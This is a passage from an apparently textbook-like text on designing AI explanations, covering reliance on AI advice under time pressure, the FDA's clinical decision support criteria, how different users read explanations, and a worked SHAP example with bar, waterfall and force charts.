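Professionals also relied more on AI advice under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study. The study measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. Among the 28 participants in this comparison, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

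The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the second step usually made them rely on the advice less, presumably because changing one's mind takes time. *From 911 to Hospital*, however, cites research in which enough time after the advice reduced blind agreement. Both findings can hold if people with more time accept more good advice and catch more bad advice, but designers can't assume that every kind of time pressure leads to overreliance.

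Medical studies of AI explanations measure time in ways that are hard to compare. The examples in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) range from mean completion time in seconds to people's sense of whether the AI sped up or slowed down their work. Completion time is more useful for deciding whether an interface fits a task, provided the study also counts errors.

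### The FDA's four criteria

In the US, the time available also affects how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. The agency oversees medical devices, which can include software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them:

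1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

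Software that fails any of these criteria can remain a device. It may still reach the market, but its maker must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include review before sale. The guidance is not binding, though the criteria are in the statute.

The first two criteria depend on the type of data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Two products could therefore show the same explanation and be classified differently. A product that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion however well its interface explains the output.

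One of the FDA's examples is similar to the tool that Jacobs and colleagues designed with clinicians. The software in the FDA's example takes a patient's diagnosis and demographics from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives the clinician a ranked list of authorized treatments for depression.

| Criterion | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes, since it reads only the diagnosis and demographics | Adding a brain scan, or continuous readings from a wearable sensor |
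| 2. Medical information | Passes | Adding data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| 3. Supports a professional | Passes, since the clinician gets a ranked list of options | Giving the recommendations to patients instead |
| 4. Independent review | Fails | Adding the missing evidence about the studies and treatments |

The tool fails the fourth criterion even though the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training and can see which data the tool used. She can't open the full study reports, see which studies best match her patient, or see the warnings and contraindications for each drug.

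The guidance includes a similar tool for chemotherapy that passes, and a designer can use it to work out what to add. For each treatment, the screen could show the studies that most closely match the patient, with their size, whether they were randomized and what they compared. It would also show the basis of the ranking, the warnings from the drug's label, links to the full reports and any expected information missing from the record. This would be too much to read in a short appointment if it all appeared at once. The FDA recommends putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available, much like the on-demand explanations that Jacobs and colleagues proposed.

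A SHAP chart would do little to fix this tool. It might show that the patient's age moved a drug up the list, but the clinician would still not know whether the underlying studies included anyone like her patient. The guidance gives a similar example of a model, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because the clinician cannot see the key variables behind a recommendation, which a feature attribution could show. But she also is not told which patients the data came from or whether the developers tested the model on separate data, and no explanation of a single prediction contains that information.

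The clinicians in the study by Jacobs and colleagues would face a different problem. They wanted a tool to use with the patient, but the third criterion covers recommendations to professionals. Letting a patient look at the doctor's screen is probably harmless, but a patient version of the list, sent to her phone to think over at home, would be a device under the FDA's reading.

The FDA considers time under the fourth criterion. In its view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. The experiments with aliens and pathologists fit that view. A commentary in the National Law Review warned that many health care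 settings might count as time-critical. It also noted that the FDA's first version of the 2026 guidance still mentioned time under the third criterion in at least one place. The 29 January version deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages, but several of its examples still treat the third and fourth criteria together.

The time frame of a prediction can determine whether the FDA oversees the software as a device. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device it will oversee. The heart failure alert that Dhar and colleagues imagined, which requires a clinician to respond quickly, would probably be a device too, however clear its bar chart. Designers should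 still explain such an alert, but they can't rely on the explanation to exempt it from device requirements.

Software that writes free text may raise further questions. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards.

### A warning, a busy pair of hands and a film

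Health care is unusual because it has both trained users and a regulator that cares what they can check. Three other situations limit the design in different ways.

When a mail program flags a link as a possible phishing attempt, the user about to click it will give the warning only a few seconds. That is too little time for a ranked list of features, and the reason shouldn't be hidden behind a "learn more" button, which she has no cause to press. The warning has room for one reason she can verify at a glance, for example, that the link text names her bank but the address leads to another site.

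Unlike the cautious medical design, which asks for the user's own decision before showing the advice, a warning about a suspicious message has to come first, because the reader's first decision may be the click that does the damage. Counterfactual explanations are also a poor choice. The reader can't act on "We would have let this message through if the sender's address were older", and a fraudster could learn from it what to change. She needs a way past the warning if it is wrong, since she may have no colleague to ask.

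A driver's eyes and hands are busy, so she can't read a paragraph or tap a chart to learn why the car braked. The explanation has to be a sound or a very short spoken message, and anything longer has to wait until the car has stopped. She also can't reread a spoken message, so if it gives three reasons, she will probably remember only one.

A trainee learning ultrasound moves a probe while watching the image, and has to learn why each movement improves the view. In *eXplainMR*, Wang, Sigakis and colleagues (2025) built a training system for heart ultrasound with a headset, a controller in place of the probe, and a desk in place of the patient. They first watched five experienced clinicians at work, who could find the right view but had trouble explaining how. One put it down to "muscle memory". The clinicians tended to proceed in small steps, such as a single slide or rotation that brought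 one more structure into sight.

The system copies this by breaking the task into single movements. It explains each one by comparing the current image with the next target, using a short text, labels on the live image and a 3D view of where the ultrasound plane cuts the heart. Wang and colleagues tested it on 16 trainees against a version that also worked in small steps but guided them only with the usual arrows and shadows. The time needed for one standard view fell by 73.1% with explanations and by 55.4% without. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant. Trainees with explanations did understand the anatomy better and reason more systematically about their next move, which were the main aims of the explanations.

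In this situation, the explanation can't use a separate screen, menus that need a free hand, or an account of the whole procedure at once. It can use text, which driving largely rules out, because a trainee at a desk can safely stop and read. Designers would need to reconsider how much the same system shows if it were used on a real patient in an emergency.

A bad film recommendation wastes part of a viewer's evening, and she can check it herself by watching the first ten minutes. She has time to read an explanation but little reason to. Making her choose a film before seeing the system's suggestions, as in the cautious design for doctors, would defeat the purpose of the service, and so would a page about training data and validation. "Because you watched two other heist films" is about as much explanation as she needs, perhaps with a button to tell the system to stop counting those films.

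The setting matters even here, because several people may be watching the same television. An on-screen explanation that cites one person's viewing history reveals it to everyone in the room. The designer may have to give a vaguer reason, or show the specific one only on that person's phone.

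## Who the users are, what they ask and which forms they understand

Before choosing between a chart and a paragraph, a designer should find out what the users know, what they are trying to do and what they want to ask the system. Designers often follow the rule of thumb that experts want detail and lay users want pictures, but neither half held up well when researchers tested it.

### Role, knowledge and goal

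Users are usually grouped first by role. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) uses a common division into AI specialists, domain experts and lay users. AI specialists use explanations to check or improve the model, and domain experts can use them to learn about their own field. Lay users have their own goals and are more prone to certain biases, such as looking for confirmation of what they already believe. A fourth role is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, who may belong to any of the three groups.

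Designers need to consider both a user's role and what the user knows. For example, a refused loan applicant might build credit models for a living. Her role suggests a plain sentence, but she could probably read a SHAP chart faster than the loan officer. Like any other applicant, she still wants to know what she can change or contest, and a chart chosen only to suit her knowledge may not tell her that.

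*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh et al., 2021) argues that designers should describe people by their knowledge and goals instead of their job titles. A person may know about machine learning, the subject of the data or the setting in which the system operates, and may have learned it through study, practice or personal experience. For example, someone who has lived with diabetes for thirty years may have no medical training but know things about her own blood sugar that her doctor doesn't. Goals range from long-term ones, such as deciding whether to rely on a system at all, to completing an immediate task.

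Users may also lack the knowledge their job title implies. In the tutoring study *AI Knows Best?*, participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without AI, the trained tutors were right 69.6% of the time and people recruited online 71.4%, not a significant difference. Everyone had first completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have closed an earlier gap. The task was also hard, and both groups scored only a few points above the 65% they would have got by approving everything, since 13 of the 20 responses in each set were good praise. A designer can check for missing knowledge with little effort by giving a few people from each group some real cases without the AI.

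Training can also change how people interpret the same information. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, describe earlier fieldwork on how business analysts and data scientists read a model's accuracy score. The analysts used it to judge whether the whole model was good or bad, while the data scientists used it to think about which kinds of error the model made. The two groups would therefore interpret an accuracy of 88% differently even if the interface displayed it identically to both.

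### Collecting the questions

Once a designer knows roughly who the users are, the next step is to list their likely questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller worked with people who design AI products to compile a "question bank" for this purpose in *Questioning the AI* (2020). It includes questions about a model's data, output and performance, how it works, why it gave a result, why it didn't give another, and what would happen if something changed. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues use a similar list of "what", "why", "why not", "what if" and "how" questions in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024).

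The system that Nimmo and colleagues built shows what these questions look like in practice. It labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic and lists the ten words that mattered most, using LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to the behaviour of the real one around a single case. In one comment, the writer grumbles that political correctness has put an end to "bastard", a word people had used for centuries. That word has a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic", and the next most important word, "perfectly", has a weight of 0.030. A moderator who finds this comment among the flagged ones might ask:

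| Question | In the moderator's words | Explanation that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the system flag this? | Local feature attribution: one word carried nearly all the weight |
| Why not? | Why didn't it treat this as harmless, like the comment above? | A counterfactual, or a similar comment that passed with the difference marked |
| What if? | What if the writer had chosen a milder word? | A box where the moderator can edit the comment and see the new prediction |
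| How? | How does it decide in general? | A global explanation, such as the most influential words across all comments or a set of simple rules |

Questions don't map one-to-one to explanation types, since an example or a rule can also answer "why". Some questions can't be answered by any explanation method. If a content moderator asks how often the system is wrong about quoted insults, someone has to measure the error rate and document it. A clinician who needs to know which patients' data a mammogram tool was trained on also depends on documentation.

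The list should also tell the designer what to leave out. In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends videos and articles to students. They dropped its "how" explanation because most users of an earlier system had found it too technical or unnecessary. In the new study, 36 of the 54 participants said the detailed "why" explanation was more than they needed to decide whether to watch a video.

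Users can't always name their questions in advance. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, point out that dialogue-based explanation tools rely on people knowing what to ask. Designers can often find questions that an interview misses by watching someone use the system on real cases. A good list of questions determines only what the explanation should contain, so the designer still has to find a form that people read correctly.

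### Lay users like pictures more than they understand them

*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared visual and textual explanations among people with different levels of expertise. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood the textual ones better, so a designer who followed their preference would have chosen the form they were more likely to misread. A hybrid of chart and text improved lay users' understanding compared with the chart alone. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) attribute the mismatch between preference and understanding to a bias in which people can misinterpret a complicated explanation and still prefer it to a simpler one.

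Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, report a similar split for book recommendations. They interviewed 12 people about a graph that linked readers to the books they had read. The interviewees wanted to know more about the books, so the researchers redesigned the graph to connect books that had readers in common and used colour to show features such as genre. They then showed 66 people three explanations of a recommendation: the new graph, a SHAP chart and a sentence naming similar books the person had chosen earlier. The graph was the favourite, ranked first by 29 people and last by 13. But people scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph (p = 0.046).

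That result is weaker than it sounds, because people could do well by repeating what they had read. The study measured objective understanding by how far they agreed with three statements, one of which was that the system had recommended the book because it resembled their earlier choices, and they had just read that in the sentence. Expertise with AI made no overall difference to the scores. Only the 23 people with the most AI experience did better with text than with the graph, the opposite of what the rule of thumb predicts. The 11 with the least experience showed no significant difference, but in such a small group only a very large difference would have been detectable.

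Ain and colleagues had 54 participants each use a visual and a textual version of the same explanations, and 46 preferred the visual one. Participants also rated their trust in the system higher with the visual version (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale), along with their satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 on a five-point scale). Ratings of control and transparency did not differ significantly. These results fit with Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert's finding that people like pictures, but they do not show that people understand pictures better, because Ain and colleagues did not test understanding. The comparison also slightly favoured the visual version, which displayed its similarity scores straight away while the textual one hid them behind a button, and some participants said they liked not having to click.

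Ain and colleagues describe the higher trust as "appropriate", meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and recognize when it is wrong. A questionnaire about trust can't establish that. People's ratings of their own understanding can also be unreliable. In a study by Nimmo and colleagues, 149 participants reviewed comments for 20 minutes, rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 5, and then answered 12 questions about it. Their ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.014). Trust rose slightly with rated understanding (0.204) but was unrelated to the test score (0.029). The study covered one system with one type of explanation, but it is a good reason to discount studies that only ask people whether they understood.

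Two larger studies of combined formats have this limitation. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in an app for people with chronic pain, who record a flare-up and get advice on coping with the next one. A chart showed which themes in a person's entry, such as frustration, had led to the advice. A text explained, for example, that negative emotions make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can help. Each of the 262 participants used either the chart or the text, then a version with both. They strongly preferred the combination, though their ratings of the versions hardly differed except on usefulness. Since the combination always came second and contained everything in the first version, participants may have preferred it partly because it gave them more information. Adding text to the chart helped more than adding the chart to the text.

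Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without a written explanation by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least exposure to explainable AI gained the most. The rise in trust came partly from people feeling that they understood more. If that feeling is as loosely tied to knowledge as it was for Nimmo and colleagues' participants, fluent text may make people trust charts they still can't read.

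A chart without words is the riskiest choice for lay users, even if they ask for one. Adding a sentence that states the main point takes little effort, and in the one experiment here that compared a chart with a hybrid of chart and text on correct understanding, the hybrid did better. Designers still need to check that readers understand the point correctly.

### AI training and faith in numbers

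People with AI training read explanations differently, but their training doesn't protect them from bad ones. Ehsan and colleagues showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. Another only announced the move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed the unlabeled values its program had calculated for the possible moves, so viewers couldn't tell what the numbers were or which move each belonged to.

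The viewers were 96 students on a US university AI course and 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, how confident they were in it, and whether they would give it another chance after a failure.

The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on all five qualities. They also ranked the robot that showed numbers above the one that announced its moves on intelligence, although they found the numbers harder to understand. Some wrote that math had an "aura of intelligence", and others expected to be able to act on the numbers later, even if they couldn't understand them yet. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) explain in *Explainability Pitfalls* that this hope was misplaced because the numbers show how highly the program rated each move but not why, so they would not have helped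 anyone find the cause of a failure.

The crowd workers ranked the robot that showed numbers below the one that made announcements on everything except intelligence, where they had no significant preference among the three robots. In their comments, some took the fact that they couldn't understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The evidence is stronger for the students, because their rankings show this faith. For the crowd workers, the evidence is only their comments and the lack of a significant preference on intelligence, although it is odd that they didn't rate a robot that gave its reasons as more intelligent than one that showed unreadable numbers.

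The crowd workers' other rankings cast doubt on the assumption that lay users mainly want to hear "why". On understandability, confidence and whether the robot deserved a second chance, they didn't significantly prefer the robot that gave reasons to the one that only announced its moves. With 53 people, the study could have missed a moderate preference. The groups also differed in more than AI training, since one consisted of students at a single university who had just taken exams on the kind of algorithm the robots used. The rankings recorded only the viewers' impressions, and the study didn't test what they had understood.

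Unlabelled numbers are bad for specialists too, and perhaps worse for them, because they may assume they will work out the meaning later. Ehsan and Riedl suggest using "what if" scenarios to make readers think about the numbers instead of just accepting them, but they did not test this.

There is little evidence that specialists benefit from more detail. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten machine learning novices and ten experts used SHAP and two kinds of global chart in a no-code tool for building models. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher, while experts were more critical of how detailed and complete they were. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). No participant saw a more detailed version, so the study doesn't show whether extra detail would have helped.

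### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the subject has a clearer effect than knowledge of AI and bears more directly on whether a reader can judge an explanation. Wang and Yin tested this in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), with randomized experiments on four common types of explanation. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, a subject they felt they knew something about. In the other, they predicted the type of forest in an area, where they felt much less sure. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model better, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

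On the forest task, many of the explanations produced none of these benefits. On the reoffending task, feature contributions did better than the other types, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's reliability. Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference between the tasks. Most people have some idea whether a string of earlier offences is a sensible reason to expect another, but few know which trees to expect at a given elevation and soil type. People have no grounds to disagree with an explanation they can't compare with anything they know. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so familiarity may not be the whole cause. An experiment that showed English speakers digits from an unfamiliar Indian script made a tighter comparison, because it kept the task the same and varied only the material.

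*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups that differed in actual skill, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Participants judged eight news items, first alone and then with an AI's rating of how truthful each item was. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and some saw the rating with a short written justification. The researchers set the AI to be badly wrong on two of the eight items.

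Working alone, the crowd workers were 73% accurate and the journalists 88%. With the AI, the crowd workers improved to 82%, while the journalists stayed about the same at 89%. The journalists were also less likely than the crowd workers to follow the AI when it was wrong. They still rated the explanations as useful, so a designer relying on their ratings would have misjudged who needed help.

Schmitt and colleagues tested too few journalists to support their claim that written justifications brought crowd workers close to expert level. They based it on the gap between the two groups no longer being significant, but only ten journalists saw the justifications. Only eight saw the rating alone, and the gap wasn't quite significant there either (p = 0.06). The justifications were also better than most systems could be expected to produce. People wrote them using sources such as fact-checking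 websites, so they gave readers new evidence about the story as well as a reason for the label.

In the tutoring study, GPT-4 wrote the reasons from the response itself, and these reasons did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 responses. The table shows how often people made a mistake in each situation.

| Screen | Errors when the AI was wrong (tutors / crowd workers) | Errors when the AI was right (tutors / crowd workers) | Overall accuracy (tutors / crowd workers) |
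|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 70% / 74% |
| Label and written reasons | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 73% / 75% |
| Label and highlights | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 71% / 76% |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 73% / 77% |

Written reasons made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no significant effect either way. When tutors saw reasons as well as the label, they made about 0.8 fewer errors on the 16 responses where the AI was right and about 0.4 more on the four where it was wrong, a net reduction of less than half an error per 20 responses. If tutors kept responding to the reasons in the same way, the reasons would start to lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. Tutors also spent about 10 seconds on each response with the reasons, compared with about 6 with the label alone.

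When people judged the responses in the second column without any AI, they still got just over half of them wrong, so the AI had failed on hard cases and did not cause all of the errors in that column.

Tutors resisted the AI more than the crowd workers did, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected some good advice. Always agreeing with the AI would have scored 80%, better than either group did on any screen. Journalists had good reason to be sceptical because their judgement was better than the AI's, but the tutors' was not. Designers who say that experts rely on AI less need to know whether those experts have better judgement than the AI.

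Persuasive text can also lead people with domain knowledge to rely too much on an AI. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues found this in a study of 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with an AI that gave written explanations. Adding heatmaps reduced the problem. Combining text and visuals may help both experts and lay users, for different reasons. Lay users in the earlier experiment needed text to read a chart properly, while these practitioners seem to have used the heatmaps to check the text.

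### Does it help to personalise explanations?

Some researchers hope to fit explanations to each user's age, experience or personality. This is worth the effort only if different people do best with different forms, and finding that some people understand less than others doesn't show that. If older users score lower on every available chart, choosing among those charts for them gains nothing, and they need a better chart or more help.

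Nimmo and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics predict how well people understand a system that explains itself. Gender, experience with AI and most personality traits made no significant difference. Understanding scores fell by roughly one point out of 15 for every 20 years of age, and people who rated themselves more open to new ideas also scored lower. Age and the personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that lay users are probably more alike than different, and questioned the pursuit of finely personalised explanations.

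The study gives less direct support for this than it could have, because all participants saw the same kind of explanation, so it can't show whether another form would have suited the older ones better. Its finding about AI experience also covers a limited range, since nobody rated their own experience above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and most were well below that.

Ain and colleagues tested whether ten user characteristics, including personality traits, technical expertise and familiarity with visualizations, changed how people rated visual and textual explanations on four measures. Four of the 40 combinations were significant. Agreeable people felt more in control with visuals, conscientious people reported more trust and more satisfaction with them, and visuals raised trust less among people who decide by intuition. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40, and all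 four were close to the threshold. More importantly, none of them identified a group that did better with text. Giving everyone the visual version would have lost nothing on these ratings, so personalising the form would not have improved them.

Technical expertise and familiarity with visualizations, the two user characteristics designers cite most often, made no difference in that study. In separate experiments on reading SHAP charts, the same chart worked best regardless of the reader's skill.

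The best case for personalisation comes from the pain app. Szymanski and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to trust a single format more than text and visuals combined, even though users as a whole preferred the combination. Ain and colleagues found no effect of the same trait, but they compared text with visuals and did not test the two together. Even if the finding is solid, the app could let users hide the chart or the text with a button. It would not need a personality questionnaire, which many people with a pain flare-up would reasonably refuse to fill in.

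### Which differences to design for

None of these experiments compared groups of users with different goals, so the idea that an applicant, a loan officer and a developer need different explanations is still based on reasoning about their tasks. It has been tested less than the effect of features such as text highlights.

| Difference between users | State of the evidence | What a designer can do |
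|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Shown to matter for how much people gain from AI help | Measure it on a few cases without AI, and don't infer it from job titles |
| Familiarity with the subject | Likely to matter, though the tasks compared also differed in other ways | Describe inputs in terms the users already reason with |
| AI training | Shown to change impressions, with little evidence on understanding | Label every number, including those for specialists |
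| Goal | Assumed, on good grounds | Start from the users' questions and the decision they face |
| Familiarity with charts | Assumed to decide the best form, without support so far | Put a sentence with the main point beside the chart for everyone |
| Age | Linked to lower understanding in one study, with no form shown to fix it | Include older people when testing |
| Personality | Weak and inconsistent effects | Let users show or hide parts of the explanation themselves |

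## Explaining predictions from tables of data

The type of data affects how easily an explanation can answer readers' questions. Tables are the most common type, and they are the easiest to start from because each column already has a name and usually a unit. An applicant, a loan officer and a developer can all understand "Balance: $4,000".

Many columns are hard to read because developers prepare tables for the model. They turn categories into codes, combine columns into ratios and keep several versions of the same fact. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that gives social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for reports of possible child abuse. It used more than 400 features (the input columns), which people had chosen by hand and written in ordinary words. When the researchers added charts of feature contributions, most of the confusion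 and distrust came from the features, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The model was already a linear regression, so a simpler model would hardly have helped.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, which divides a payout among players in a game who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average one. The contribution of feature *i* is

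φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *d* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when it knows only the features in *S* and fills in the others from background data, such as other applicants' files. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when the model learns feature *i* as well. The first is a weight that depends on how many features it already knew.

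Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that the refused applicant will default. She earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and has been in her job for a year. The bank refuses anyone at 20% or above. These invented figures give the average prediction for each combination of known features:

| What the model knows | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Income | 8% |
| Balance | 20% |
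| Time in job | 12% |
| Income and balance | 16% |
| Income and time in job | 10% |
| Balance and time in job | 28% |
| All three | 24% |

Learning her balance first raises the risk by 10 points. Learning it after her income raises the risk by 8, after her time in the job by 16, and after both by 14. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the first case, 1/6 for each of the two middle ones and 1/3 for the last:

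- Balance: 10/3 + 8/6 + 16/6 + 14/3 = +12
- Time in job: 2/3 + 2/6 + 8/6 + 8/3 = +5
- Income: −2/3 − 4/6 − 2/6 − 4/3 = −3

Adding the contributions to the average prediction of 10% gives the applicant's prediction: 10 + 12 + 5 − 3 = 24%. The averaging is needed because, in this model, a low balance raises the predicted risk more when the applicant is also new in her job, and there is no better reason to assign the extra risk to one feature than to the other.

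Calculating each feature's contribution exactly requires evaluating every combination of features. Three features have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations or uses a faster method designed for the type of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way to divide a prediction has three desirable properties, one of which is that the contributions add up to the prediction. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof starts from a fixed v(S), which someone has to choose. A developer can fill in a missing balance with zero, the average balance, the balances of all applicants or those of applicants with similar incomes. Each choice can give different contributions, so the proof does not make SHAP the only correct way to divide a prediction, although people sometimes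 describe it that way.

The way contributions are calculated affects how clear people find a chart. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, the same bar chart with contributions from eight versions of the Shapley value, and compared these with no explanation. The version that replaced missing features with zero was among the most confusing, while the clearest drew each missing value separately from other cases. A designer should therefore check which version the software uses before blaming the chart. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by roughly half, so even a clear chart may make people more confident without improving their decisions.

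### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

The drawings below show the three contributions in the three usual ways.

```
BAR CHART (percentage points)

                     lowers | raises
Balance $4,000              |############  +12
Time in job 1 year          |#####          +5
Income $50,000           ###|               -3

WATERFALL PLOT (read from the bottom up)

Risk in %            0    5    10   15   20   25
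Prediction 24%                               |
Balance      +12                 >>>>>>>>>>>>
Time in job   +5            >>>>>
Income        -3            <<<
Average 10%                    |

FORCE PLOT

Risk in %            0    5    10   15   20   25
                            JJJJJBBBBBBBBBBBB|III

J = time in job +5, B = balance +12, I = income -3
| = prediction, 24%
```

The bar chart shows only the size and direction of each contribution. In the waterfall plot, each bar starts where the one below it ends, so the reader can follow the sum from the average to the prediction. The force plot puts all the contributions on one line. Features that raise the risk are on the left, features that lower it are on the right, and the two groups meet at the prediction.

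*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra information in waterfall and force plots helps. The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features. Each participant saw two of the three charts, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the predicted price, and the combined effect of several features.

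In the first experiment, with 267 people, participants did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on the questions about adding up, which waterfall plots should make easier. They seemed to do worse with force plots. On the easiest questions, the fitted model implies that a typical participant would be right about 87% of the time with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. The gap appeared mainly when people saw the force plot first, so unfamiliarity may explain some of it.

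For the second experiment, with 279 people, the researchers changed the waterfall chart to read from top to bottom and moved the price-raising features in the force plot to the right. Neither change clearly helped, although the force plot's disadvantage may have shrunk. Across all 546 participants, no chart was better suited to people with more visual skill or AI experience than to others. Participants who knew more about AI did slightly worse overall.

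The bar chart is the sensible default because it is the simplest option and no other option did better. If the reader needs to check the total, a line of text such as "average 10%, this applicant 24%" takes less room than a waterfall chart.

### How many features to show

A model may use thirty features, but few readers want a chart with thirty bars. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how much detail people can use. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as the dollars it added per bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, and everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

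People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw eight features and no coefficients, even though the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient corrected the mistake less than people who could not, whether the model used two features or eight. The researchers suspected that the detail had distracted people from the odd apartment. Their fourth experiment supports this,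 because the difference nearly disappeared when they added a note that the apartment was unusual. People shown the coefficients also did better in the third experiment, in which everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model.

These participants saw coefficients instead of SHAP contributions, so the result may not carry over exactly. It still suggests showing a few contributions beside the full record of the case, with a warning when the combination of values is rare. The warning helps users spot errors more than adding another contribution to the chart would.

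A chart that leaves out some features should still show their combined contribution. If it shows only balance and time in the job, a reader who adds those two contributions to the average gets 27% instead of the predicted 24%, and may conclude that the chart is wrong. A row labelled "everything else: −3" accounts for the difference.

The studies do not establish how many features an explanation should show, and consumers and the US regulator seem to disagree about how many reasons a loan explanation needs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that analysts were less confident when the contributions were concentrated in a few features, which contradicts the usual belief that shorter explanations are more convincing. But greater confidence did not come with better accuracy, so it is a poor reason to show more features.

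### How to name and group them

Designers who need names that applicants understand can ask people what words they would use. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets*, the case study of loan denials, did this with crowd workers, who imagined that a bank's AI had refused them a $12,000 car loan and wrote down possible reasons. The first surveys described the applicant or listed typical features, and people mostly repeated what they had just read. The later versions left both out and got more varied answers.

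The researchers sorted 2,432 responses into 16 categories containing 60 specific reasons. The "Job" category, for example, includes having no job and having an unstable one. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* concludes that names in existing credit data, such as "external risk estimate" and "trades with high utilization ratio", do not help applicants, who look for income, debt, job and credit. The surveys show which words people use, but the researchers did not test whether explanations in those words were easier to understand.

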